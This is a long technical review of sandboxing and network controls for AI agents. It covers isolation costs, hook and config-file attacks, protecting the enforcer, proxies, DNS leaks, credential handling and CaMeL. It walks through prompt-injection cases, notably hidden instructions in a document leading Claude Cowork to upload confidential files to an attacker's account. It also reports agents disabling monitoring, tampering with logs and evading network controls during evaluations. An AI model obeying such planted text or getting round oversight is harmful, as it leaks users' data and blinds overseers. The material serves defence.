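In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed 144 programming tasks that ran in containers. The median task took 8.1 minutes. The model's reasoning accounted for 40–45% of the total time, and preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48%. The experiment used no virtual machines, and most of the preparation time went on adjusting file ownership in container images that averaged 3.5 GB. Booting a virtual machine in 125 milliseconds would add about 0.03% to the median task, and a start-up time of 2.4 seconds would add 0.5%.

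Loading software packages is often the slow part of starting a sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages on a machine that didn't yet have the image. The container was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the packages. When they restored a snapshot with one package already loaded, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Loading packages in advance can't remove the delay entirely, because it isn't clear at the start which ones an agent will need. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, agents loaded new packages after the first turn.

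NVIDIA's argument is weaker if every command gets its own virtual machine. *AgentLens* (2026) measured a median of 40.7 milliseconds for a Python command and 2.9 milliseconds for grep, so a 125-millisecond boot would take longer than either. Over 300 commands, the boots would add 38 seconds, or 12 minutes if each took 2.4 seconds.

Each command an agent runs already has some overhead. *TraceLab* (2026) found a median of 0.13 seconds for Codex, which can include starting the shell and waiting for approval. A bare Firecracker boot would roughly double that, which many users wouldn't notice. A provider can also hide the delay by keeping virtual machines ready, as Lambda does. At 125 milliseconds per boot, Lambda needs one spare microVM for every eight it starts per second.

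In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three OpenAI models on a set of agent tasks and found that the sandboxes' processors and memory made up 16.4%, 33.5% and 74.2% of the total cost. Virtualisation accounts for only part of this sandbox cost, and much of the money pays for sandboxes that sit idle while the model is working.

Model calls are also getting cheaper relative to the hardware that runs sandboxes. Among models that reached a certain score on a programming test, the lowest price fell from $4.50 per million tokens for those released in November 2025 to $0.111 for those released in July 2026, while the price of renting processors and memory hardly changed. If this continues, companies that run thousands of sandboxes will care more about fitting 3,200 containers on a server instead of 800 microVMs. For one developer with one virtual machine per task, NVIDIA's view seems right.

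The table lists the options, with 2019 figures from Young and colleagues, 2020 figures from Agache and colleagues, and 2025 figures from *Goldilocks Isolation*. The studies used different machines and methods, so only figures from the same year are directly comparable.

| Isolation | What must fail before code reaches the host | What it can run | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The restrictions on the language | Part of one language | Very little |
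| WebAssembly in a browser | The WebAssembly runtime, then the browser's sandbox | Python with many of its packages, but not a normal Linux system | No figures from NVIDIA |
| Container | The host's kernel | Almost all Linux software | Start-up 0.57 s (2025) |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the Gofer or the host's kernel | Most Linux software | Start-up 0.68 s (2025); opening outside files 216 times slower than in a container (2019) |
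| Firecracker | The monitor and then its jailer, or KVM, or the processor | Almost all Linux software | Boot under 0.125 s and 3 MB for the monitor (2020); full start-up 2.4 s (2025) |
| Full virtual machine | A much larger monitor, or the host's virtualisation software, or the processor | Almost any operating system | 131 MB for the monitor (QEMU, 2020); start-up typically takes seconds |

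## Which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox

A virtual machine or gVisor protects the host only from code that runs inside it, and parts of an agent often run outside. The model usually runs on its provider's servers. The user's computer runs the loop that calls the model, the commands that the loop starts, and file tools, which read and edit files without going through a shell. Users can add extensions such as tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra functions like querying a database. Some component must also enforce the sandbox's rules, for example by checking each outgoing connection.

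Developers who use a sandbox run the agent's commands inside it and try to keep the component that enforces the sandbox out of the commands' reach. They disagree mainly about whether the agent loop should also run inside. File tools and extensions often run outside it by default.

### The whole agent inside

The first version of Claude Cowork ran the agent loop, the commands and the tool servers in one virtual machine. The only user files in the machine were those in the chosen workspace and a settings folder. Passwords and keys stayed in the host operating system's keychain.

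In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox's limits apply. That process can run a command with the user's full access if planted text persuades the model or a tired user clicks "approve". Cowork's first version had no such process because Anthropic wanted limits that nobody could waive. This suited its users, who are mostly office workers, since someone who has never used a shell can't judge whether a command that finds and deletes temporary files is safe.

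If the sales analyst had opened the supplier's spreadsheet in that version, the harmful script could have damaged other files in the workspace but couldn't have opened the cloud credentials. Cowork had no way to prompt the analyst for an exception. Cowork can also share a folder as read-only, or allow writing but not deletion, which reduces the possible damage to the workspace.

Claude Code users can get a similar layout by running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Anthropic recommends this for unattended work, because Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only shell commands.

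The drawback of running everything in one sandbox is that the model's scripts get the same access as the agent program, which needs more than its commands do. The program has to connect to the model's provider, and usually to sign-in servers, and write to its own settings folder. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to the settings can add extensions or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. It also tells users to install the runtime outside every folder the agent can write to; otherwise the agent could alter the program that confines it.

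An agent that runs inside a sandbox can't run if the sandbox fails to start, so Cowork couldn't help its users find the fault when this happened. Its tool servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and an update to the machine could break them. Some had to run on the host anyway because they needed a database or another program there.

### The agent outside

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop to the host but kept running Claude's code in the virtual machine. If the machine crashes, Claude can still reply and help the user debug it. The company judges that this weakens security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and addresses the code can reach.

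That argument covers generated code but not the local tool servers, which also moved to the host. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets company administrators decide which ones to allow. A tool server on the host normally has the same access as the user's account. If one has a function that can read any file, a compromised step can call it and get the credentials without running any code in the virtual machine.

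| | Model loop | Commands | Local tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its built-in sandbox | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Claude Code in the sandbox runtime | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Cowork, first version | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Cowork now | Outside | Inside | Outside |

In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) applies the agent-outside layout to third-party agents. The agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) runs on the user's Mac as usual but sends each command to a small server on the same machine, which runs it in a Linux sandbox containing only the folders the user has chosen. The sandbox has no network access unless the user turns on a proxy and lists the permitted hosts. "External" means outside the agent, and the sandbox can still run on the same computer.

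Willison released three prototypes with the research lab Prime Radiant. One uses v86, which emulates a PC processor in WebAssembly. Another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses QEMU through a Microsoft tool called Quicksand. All three accept the same requests, so a user can combine any of the agents with any of the sandboxes.

Willison also considered running the agent inside the sandbox, as the hosting company Fly does with its Sprites product. An agent there can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, which leads to odd behaviour. The boundary is easier to define and audit when the agent runs outside. Willison also wanted to protect people who use cheaper models or models that run on their own computers. These models make more mistakes and are easier to fool, and the command checkers in Claude Code and Codex are built into those products. An external sandbox applies the same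 limits whichever model writes the command.

Running the agent outside the sandbox works only if every tool that matters is redirected into it. In Willison's example with Pi, the user starts the agent with its built-in tools turned off, so that reading and editing files also go through the sandbox. A file tool left on would work directly on the Mac. The commands run in Linux, so they can't use software that exists only for macOS. The agent program also keeps the user's full access while it processes text from the sandbox, so a bug in it could expose the host.

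Keeping the agent program outside the sandbox protects it from the code it runs, while putting it inside also protects the host from the agent program. A developer with a well-tested agent and no extensions probably loses little by keeping it outside. The case for putting everything inside is much stronger when the agent has many extensions or the project is unfamiliar.

### Hooks, tool servers and configuration files

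Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves file tools, tool servers and hooks running directly on the host. A hook is a command that the agent program runs automatically at a set moment, for example to tidy the code after every edit or to block changes to production files. Hooks are more dependable than instructions in the prompt because the model doesn't decide whether they run.

A hook's command is stored in a settings file, so anyone who can edit the file can choose the command. The same is true of local tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, because their settings include the command that starts the server. According to NVIDIA, hooks and these start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, and so do scripts in "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular jobs.

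A script can get code to run on the host without breaking out of the sandbox. Suppose an analyst's workspace contains the agent's project settings, and the sandbox lets commands write to them. A harmful script adds a hook to those settings. When the analyst next starts the agent, the agent program reads the settings and runs the hook with the analyst's full access. If the analyst shares the folder through Git, the hook can reach every colleague who copies the project.

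Some configuration files contain only text, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions that Claude Code loads. An attacker who changes that file can influence the model in every later session.

Because of these risks, NVIDIA's ban on agents writing to their configuration files allows no exceptions, even with the user's approval. If a setting has to change, the user should edit the file by hand. An agent therefore can't set up its own hooks or tool servers, even when the user asks for help. This inconvenience seems worth accepting, since users would probably approve requests to change these files as automatically as any others.

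Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks some of these writes without any configuration. It protects the project's list of tool servers, its custom commands and its Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. The user has to block writes to each of the other settings files individually. NVIDIA also recommends sandboxing the whole code editor and everything it starts, which would contain a harmful hook even if one got into the settings.

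### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A ban on writing to settings doesn't help if the harmful settings arrive with the project. Claude Code reads some of its settings from the project folder so that a team can share them. When a user first opens a folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust its contents. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws that undermined this prompt. Their employer, the security company Check Point, reported the flaws to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

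The first involved a hook that ran when Claude Code started. The trust question said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected a second prompt before the hook ran. But it ran as soon as they clicked "Yes, proceed". Anthropic responded in August with a clearer warning.

The second flaw was that a project could turn on Claude Code settings that automatically approved the project's own tool servers. In the researchers' test, the server's start-up command opened a calculator before anyone could answer the trust question. Anthropic fixed this in September.

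The third didn't require the project to run any code. A project could change where Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust question, and each contained the user's API key, which gives access to their Anthropic account. An attacker could have received the key and used it to read and change files that the user's whole team shared. Anthropic fixed this in December by delaying all requests until the user had agreed.

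A sandbox around the shell commands would have stopped none of these attacks, because the agent program itself started the hook and the tool server and sent the key. A sandbox around the whole agent would have limited what the hook and the tool server could reach. It could also have stopped the attack that took the key if its network rules had allowed connections only to Anthropic.

Anthropic describes a hook that ran before the trust prompt appeared. The company says its general fix is to wait until the user accepts the prompt before reading or acting on a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like an incoming request from the internet.

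This fix relies heavily on the user's answer. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what a project could do after the user had trusted it but before they had typed anything. By the time of that study, Codex asked users to review each new or changed hook separately, but a project could still make it start a tool server without that review. A project's settings could also make Claude Code itself run a file from the project in place of Git. Neither attack needed a reply from the model or approval of a shell command.

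Codex's review covers only the text of the hook, so a familiar hook can run a script that has changed. Datadog Security Labs concludes that trusting a project is like running its setup script. It recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

### Keeping the enforcer out of reach

The component that enforces the rules needs protection from the code it controls. If a script can stop a proxy or edit its list of permitted addresses, it can remove the network limits. A script that can change the log can also hide what it did. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, audits have found agents that disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

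Running the code in a virtual machine doesn't protect the enforcing component if that component runs there too. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic expects two of them to keep working if the agent gains full control of the machine, because they work outside the guest kernel. The other four work inside it, so the agent could turn them off. Anthropic kept those four minimal and relies mainly on the other two.

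In OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, the user deals only with a program called the gateway, which creates agents and receives the rules and credentials for each one. The gateway starts a supervisor for every agent. The agent runs in a sandbox, as the child of a small, unprivileged process called the broker.

When the agent runs a script that tries to open a web page, the broker uses seccomp to intercept the connection request and forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination against the rules. If they permit it, the supervisor opens the connection itself, adds any credentials the request needs and relays the data. The broker controls file access with Landlock rules, which it applies before the agent starts.

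Another component, the compute driver, can put the sandbox and the supervisor in separate containers. It also closes every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor. A script that took over the broker could send the supervisor any request, but the supervisor would still check each one.

NVIDIA arrived at this separation in stages. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the earlier design, in which the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that escaped those restrictions would have been in the same container as the program enforcing them.

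Even a well-protected supervisor can enforce rules that allow too much. OpenShell includes a tool that uses formal logic to check what a set of rules permits. NVIDIA says the tool can either prove that the permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator or find an example of an action that would exceed it. Rice's theorem needn't prevent this, because the tool analyses a list of permissions rather than an arbitrary program.

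If the supervisor and the sandbox are in separate containers, a serious flaw in the kernel they share could still give the agent's code control of both.

### Airlock's two virtual machines

Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues developed at Imperial College London and Microsoft, addresses this by putting OpenShell's supervisor and the agent in separate virtual machines. The workload machine contains the agent, its tools and the broker, and the Airlock machine contains the supervisor, the gateway and the compute driver. Both are confidential virtual machines, so the processor and its firmware prevent even the host's operating system from reading their memory. If they were ordinary virtual machines, an agent that escaped to the host could attack the supervisor from there.

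Abdollahi and colleagues use an unusually pessimistic threat model, in which an attacker controls everything in the workload machine, including its kernel, and the host may be helping the attacker. They trust the hardware, the firmware, the software in the Airlock machine and the user's chosen rules.

The workload machine can reach the network and files only through two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files. The Airlock machine operates both through memory that only the two machines share. A compromised kernel can bypass the broker and its Landlock rules, but every file and connection request still has to go through the Airlock machine. The real credentials stay in the Airlock machine, so the agent wouldn't have them even if it found another route to the network.

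The Airlock machine also logs file accesses and connections, and sends the log to an online ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web (HTTPS) connection can't open until the ledger has recorded it. If an attacker later took over the Airlock machine too, they could hide at most a few seconds of earlier file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups, but nobody could trust entries written after the takeover.

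No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale when the team tested Airlock, so they emulated those features on a small development board. Data moved between the two machines 51–70% more slowly than between two programs in one machine. Even the lowest speed, 4.1 gigabits a second, exceeded the board's network card limit of 2.5 gigabits a second. Very short messages were slightly faster than before. Most file operations lost no more than 14% of their speed, but writing small pieces of data and waiting for each to reach the disk cut throughput by 35%.

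The team then ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with and without Airlock. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Work on the board took 33% longer, but calls to the model made up more than 70% of the total time. The online ledger added another 4%, mostly because each new HTTPS connection waited about a quarter of a second.

These estimates are rough because the number of steps the agent took varied from run to run. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, probably by chance. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. They expect lower overheads on real hardware. Adapting the design to Intel or AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation.

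Airlock's guarantees also depend on the Airlock machine handling hostile requests correctly. That machine runs its own Linux kernel, the supervisor, and the programs that serve files, and a bug in any of them might give the agent a way in. The guarantees don't cover physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, or attacks that only stop the system from working. Airlock also can't remove every covert channel between the agent and a cooperating host.

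The guarantees also don't cover misuse of services that the rules allow. If the analyst's rules let the agent read the sales figures and connect to a file-sharing site, a harmful script could upload the figures to an attacker's account there. The supervisor would open the connection, and the ledger would permanently record it.

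## Network access and credentials

A sandbox that blocks every network connection prevents a script from uploading private data, such as sales figures, to a file-sharing site. An agent that only draws a chart can still do its job, but most agents need some network access. A coding agent installs packages, reads documentation and pushes its changes to a shared repository, and many of the services it uses require a password or key. Whoever sets up the sandbox has to decide which connections to allow and where to store the credentials.

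### Proxies and allowlists

Sandboxed code can usually reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. To download a package, a script sends the proxy a request to connect to the package site. The proxy checks the site's name against an allowlist, then either opens the connection and relays the data or returns an error. The list normally contains names rather than numeric addresses because, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out, the addresses of outside services keep changing.

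In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, the user can allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude names the hosts a command needs, and the second model reviews them along with the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the second model's approval opens those hosts for that command only. This is much closer to NVIDIA's advice against stored approvals than allowing a domain permanently.

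Whoever controls a domain name decides which address it points to, so an allowed name could point to a private service on the user's machine or, on a cloud server, to the address where programs get that server's credentials. Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up each allowed name and refuses the connection if the name points only to local addresses. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the name pointed to.

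Docker's *Network policies* describes a default policy for agent sandboxes that permits access to the whole internet except private networks and the user's own machine. This protects a company's internal servers but does little to stop a script from sending data to an outside server. Docker calls this setting "allowlist mode" and the strict one "denylist mode", so a user who chooses by name may get the reverse of what they wanted.

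A strict allowlist can still be long. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under tight restrictions, used one with 205 domains, adapted from the default for Claude Code's web version.

An allowlist works very well against a simple attack. In *Silent Egress* (2026), planted text told agents to send data to an attacker's server. Combining two defences in the prompt still let 56.7% of the attacks succeed. With a domain allowlist, the agent attempted the request every time, but every attempt failed. However, the attacker's server was clearly off the list, and *Silent Egress* warns that attackers who adapt may find other channels.

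### What a proxy can see

The kernel has very little information about a network request. *AgentBouncer* (2026) gives the example of a package installation and a data theft, which at the kernel level are both connections to a numeric address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

A proxy receives more information, because the program has to send it the name of the site. If the traffic stays encrypted, though, the proxy can't detect which page the program requests, whether it is downloading or uploading, or whose account it is using. The proxy also has to rely on the name the program supplies. Anthropic and Docker both warn that code can sometimes exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list.

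A proxy can see the rest of an encrypted request if it decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again before sending it on. The programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the website's. *AgentBouncer* uses this kind of proxy to judge each request by its method (roughly, whether it fetches or sends something), full web address and contents. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which is about training agents, describes a proxy with rules for particular paths and methods. This proxy also returns the reason for each refusal immediately, so that tools fail instead of hanging.

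Some programs accept only the real site's certificate, so they fail behind a proxy that decrypts traffic. Docker lets users exempt the sites these programs connect to, but its proxy then passes that traffic through without inspecting it. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting turns on decryption, but only to handle credentials, and the proxy still doesn't search the contents for stolen data.

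Searching the contents of outgoing traffic offers limited protection, because a script can encrypt the sales figures before sending them. A proxy that looks for suspicious uploads would face the same problem as a filter that looks for suspicious code. A script can send data out even under a rule that permits only downloads, by putting the data into the address of the page it requests.

### Name lookups

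Before a program can connect to a site by name, a system called DNS has to translate the name into a numeric address. The query may travel through several servers to one that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can learn which name was looked up. Code that can look up any name can therefore pass information to an outsider in the names themselves, without connecting to them.

OpenAI and Amazon both overlooked DNS as a way out of their sandboxes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a hidden DNS path led out of the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI closed it on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Amazon advertised one mode of its code interpreter as "complete isolation with no external access", but the mode still resolved public domain names, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows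 DNS queries* (2026). BeyondTrust, a security company, reported the problem to Amazon in September 2025. Amazon fixed it, then withdrew the fix and decided to change its documentation instead. It closed the gap in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust went public. The code was running in Firecracker microVMs, which did not prevent the leak.

NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated, trusted servers. This is enough only if those servers refuse or at least monitor unfamiliar names, because an ordinary DNS server forwards the query to the domain's owner. It's simpler if the sandboxed code makes no lookups and the proxy looks up only names on the allowlist, as Claude Code's proxy does.

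### The Claude Cowork disclosure

An attacker could get files out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine despite its strict allowlist. The list included api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs in order to work. Programs use that address to reach Claude and other Anthropic services, including one that stores uploaded files.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found that planted text could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's account through this service. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* covered the finding in October 2025, when it applied to the code sandbox in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Anthropic acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor showed that Cowork had the same weakness.

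In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a document found online that was supposed to help analyze them. The document contained instructions that a human reader would not notice and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asked for the analysis, Claude followed the instructions and, without needing the user's approval, used the key to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the file, which contained financial details and partial social security numbers.

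The proxy let the request through because the destination was on its allowlist. As Anthropic puts it, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration, but a similar attack also worked on Opus 4.5, which is harder to fool. Anthropic had told users to watch for suspicious actions, but PromptArmor considered it unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers.

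Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permitting a domain permits every function that anyone can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but permitting api.anthropic.com had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix is a second proxy that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued to that Cowork session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the code. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. However, code with full control of the machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

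Other permitted services raise the same problem. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so a script that can reach github.com can potentially send data to a stranger's repository. In *Avalon-M1*'s training tasks, agents had to fix old versions of real software, and a permitted package service also offered later versions, which may already contain the fixes. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more serious case from July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network controls through flaws in a package server. A rule about destinations couldn't have stopped them, because they were allowed to use that server.

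### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent holding an ordinary key can reveal it as well as use it. Anyone who obtains a copy can then use the key from anywhere. The surest protection is to keep the key out of the sandbox. NVIDIA advises starting a sandbox with an empty or minimal set of credentials and adding only what the current task needs. This takes care, since commands often inherit keys through environment variables and people leave keys in odd places. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of healthcare agents that found keys in terminal startup files, project folders and settings files that any account could read.

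If the task needs access, a trusted program outside the sandbox can issue a token that expires soon and works for only one purpose, so a thief gains much less by stealing it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that stopping an agent may not cancel tokens it has already received, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. A security team responding to an incident therefore has to stop the agent and cancel its tokens.

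The code can also use a service without having the key if the proxy adds the key after the request leaves the sandbox. Willison calls this "credential replacement" in his prototypes. In Claude Code's version, commands get a meaningless placeholder instead of the key. A script sends the placeholder with its request, and the proxy replaces it with the real key. If the script prints its settings or sends them to the model, it reveals only the placeholder.

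The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder with the real credential. If the user forgets to turn decryption on, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but nothing leaks. Programs sign each request to Amazon's cloud with a secret key, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so the proxy signs the request again with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads, and those fail.

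By default, Claude Code's proxy inserts a key into requests to every host on the allowlist, unless the user specifies which hosts should receive it. A script could therefore send the placeholder for a GitHub key to another permitted site, which would receive the real key. Specifying the right host is especially important when the allowlist is long.

There is some evidence that the basic mechanism works. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), sandboxed code logged in to GitHub through such a system, and a search of 20 environment variables and 12 places where keys are commonly stored found none. But hiding a key doesn't prevent code from misusing it. In *Caging the Agents*, an attacker who controls the agent can't read the keys but can still send requests through the proxy, which will add them. That system therefore also limits the destination, size and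 number of requests. *CapSeal* goes further by giving the agent permission for particular actions instead of a general key, though the paper offers a prototype and a test plan but no results.

### The spreadsheet with cloud storage

Suppose the sales analyst wants the finished chart in the company's cloud storage. The simplest option is for the analyst to upload it by hand, so that the sandbox needs no key or network connection. If the agent has to upload it, the allowlist must include the storage provider's address, which the provider's other customers, including the attacker, may also use.

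The table assumes that the planted cell has again led the model to write a harmful script.

| Arrangement | Can the attacker get the key? | Where can the sales figures go? | What can the script do in the company's storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst uploads the chart by hand | No | Nowhere outside the sandbox | Nothing |
| Agent can read the analyst's full key | Yes | The attacker's account with the same provider | Anything the analyst can |
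| Agent has a one-hour token for the charts folder | Only the token | The attacker's account with the same provider | Change charts for an hour |
| Proxy adds the full key | No | The attacker's account with the same provider | Anything the analyst can |
| Proxy adds a token for the charts folder and rejects all other credentials | No | The charts folder | Change charts |

In the fourth row, the script can't read the key, but it can still use it to delete the company's files. It can also include the attacker's own key and use that to upload the sales figures, as in the Cowork case. The last row adds Anthropic's fix, which stops this. Even then, the script can copy the figures into the charts folder, which exposes them if the supplier can open that folder. Anthropic warns that any set-up with network access "can still leak data the agent can read".

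### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Every permitted connection carries some risk. The best-known rule for what to withhold comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), and it is to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text that makes it read the private data and send it away. In the spreadsheet example, the three are the cloud keys, the supplier's cell and the open network connection.

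Taking away any one of these prevents the theft. Willison doesn't trust products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. Makers of AI products have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the route that let data out, but nobody does this for a user who combines tools from different makers. A single tool can also supply everything an attacker needs. One GitHub tool server could read public reports that anyone can file, open private repositories, and publish proposed changes.

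Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work on its own. Its actions need human approval or another reliable check. Property [C] is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes such as deleting records or making a payment, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

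Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details [AB], so it must ask before booking anything and can't visit web addresses it constructed itself. A research assistant reads and fills in forms anywhere on the web [AC], but in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent inside a company can change production systems [BC], but it reads only material from trusted authors.

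It can be hard to tell whether an agent lacks one of the three properties. Cowork's allowlist seemed to block most ways of sending data out, but data could still leave through one permitted address. Untrusted content is at least as hard to exclude, since it can arrive through a trusted employee, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Outside communication is probably the easiest of the three to cut off with a fixed barrier, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* calls network rules the most direct way to break the combination. Neither rule is meant to catch an agent's own mistakes.

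### What an agent loses

One objection is that the combination Willison calls lethal is also what makes agents useful. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, search the user's inbox and send replies. A coding agent needs bug reports from the public to know what to fix and access to private code to fix it, and it then publishes the result.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't fit some of the most wanted uses well, such as agents that run in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Human approval, its fallback, is also weak if people approve almost everything, as Claude Code's users did. And by the time an agent asks for approval to send a message, it has already read the private data, which OpenAI notes may still leak by another permitted route.

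The objection is strongest against an agent that needs everything at once, which many tasks don't require. The analyst's chart needs no network access. A coding agent may need the package site for a few minutes at the start and nothing after that. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, for example by reading the web first and then permanently losing its connection before it opens internal systems. The planted text would still be in its context and could still spoil the work, but the agent would have no way to send the private data out. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy supports such changes. It can apply one set of network rules during task setup, and it confirms that a stricter set is in force before the agent runs its first command.

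## Writing the program before reading untrusted text

An agent that has to send email can't do its job with the network cut off, so its sandbox must allow email. The sandbox can't distinguish an email the user wanted from one an attacker wanted, because both use the same tool and mail server.

In several designs, a model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The program then opens files, emails or web pages. Planted text can still get into the program's data, but it cannot add a new step because the program is already written.

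### How CaMeL works

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's steps and proposes an extension.

A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call the agent's tools and a second, "quarantined" model that extracts information from a document. The quarantined model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address. The privileged model never receives that value.

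An interpreter then runs the program and labels each value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or blocks the call based on the tool, its inputs and their labels. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm a risky action, according to TechSpot.

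### An address from an untrusted file

Suppose the sales analyst asks the agent to email the quarterly report to the contact named in the supplier's spreadsheet. The privileged model might write this:

```
sheet = read_file("supplier.xlsx")
contact = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact's email address", sheet)
report = read_file("quarterly_report.pdf")
send_email(contact, "Quarterly report", report)
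```

The planted cell may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't open the credentials file, and nothing it returns can add a line to the program. At worst, it returns the attacker's address as the contact.

That would be enough to steal the report, and the dual LLM pattern alone wouldn't prevent it. In CaMeL, the address carries a label showing that it came from the supplier's file. If a policy requires the recipient to come from a trusted source, the interpreter stops the email.

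It also stops the email when the address is genuine, because the real address and the false one come from the same file and so have the same label. The analyst then has to confirm the recipient or type the address into the request. A confirmation prompt could at least show the address and its origin, which are easier to judge than a shell command.

CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. Given the prompt from Anthropic's phishing exercise, its privileged model would probably have written a program that stole the credentials. A policy on who may receive the credentials might still have blocked the theft.

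### The cost in completed tasks

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results on the AgentDojo benchmark. Attackers succeeded in none of 949 attempts when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in one of 949 when it used o4-mini.

CaMeL's agents fail many tasks, though. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Security rules caused only some of the failures. In 22 tasks, the program passed the checks of both CaMeL and the extended version but didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger planning model would probably do better on these tasks.

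In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the two effects by running CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with and without its policies. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs without policies and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 70.8% without policies and 37.5% with them.

The policies stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but even without them, attacks succeeded in only five of 622 runs. Fixing the program in advance was usually enough, because in about two thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call that the program would never contain. The policies made CaMeL lose nearly half of its completed tasks to stop a handful of attacks. That looks like a poor trade on this benchmark, but an attacker who knew the design would focus on false addresses and payment details, which only the policies can catch.

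Fixing the program in advance doesn't help if the data can still determine which tools the program calls. One banking task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it exactly. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a loop to call whichever tool the file named, and the attack succeeded.

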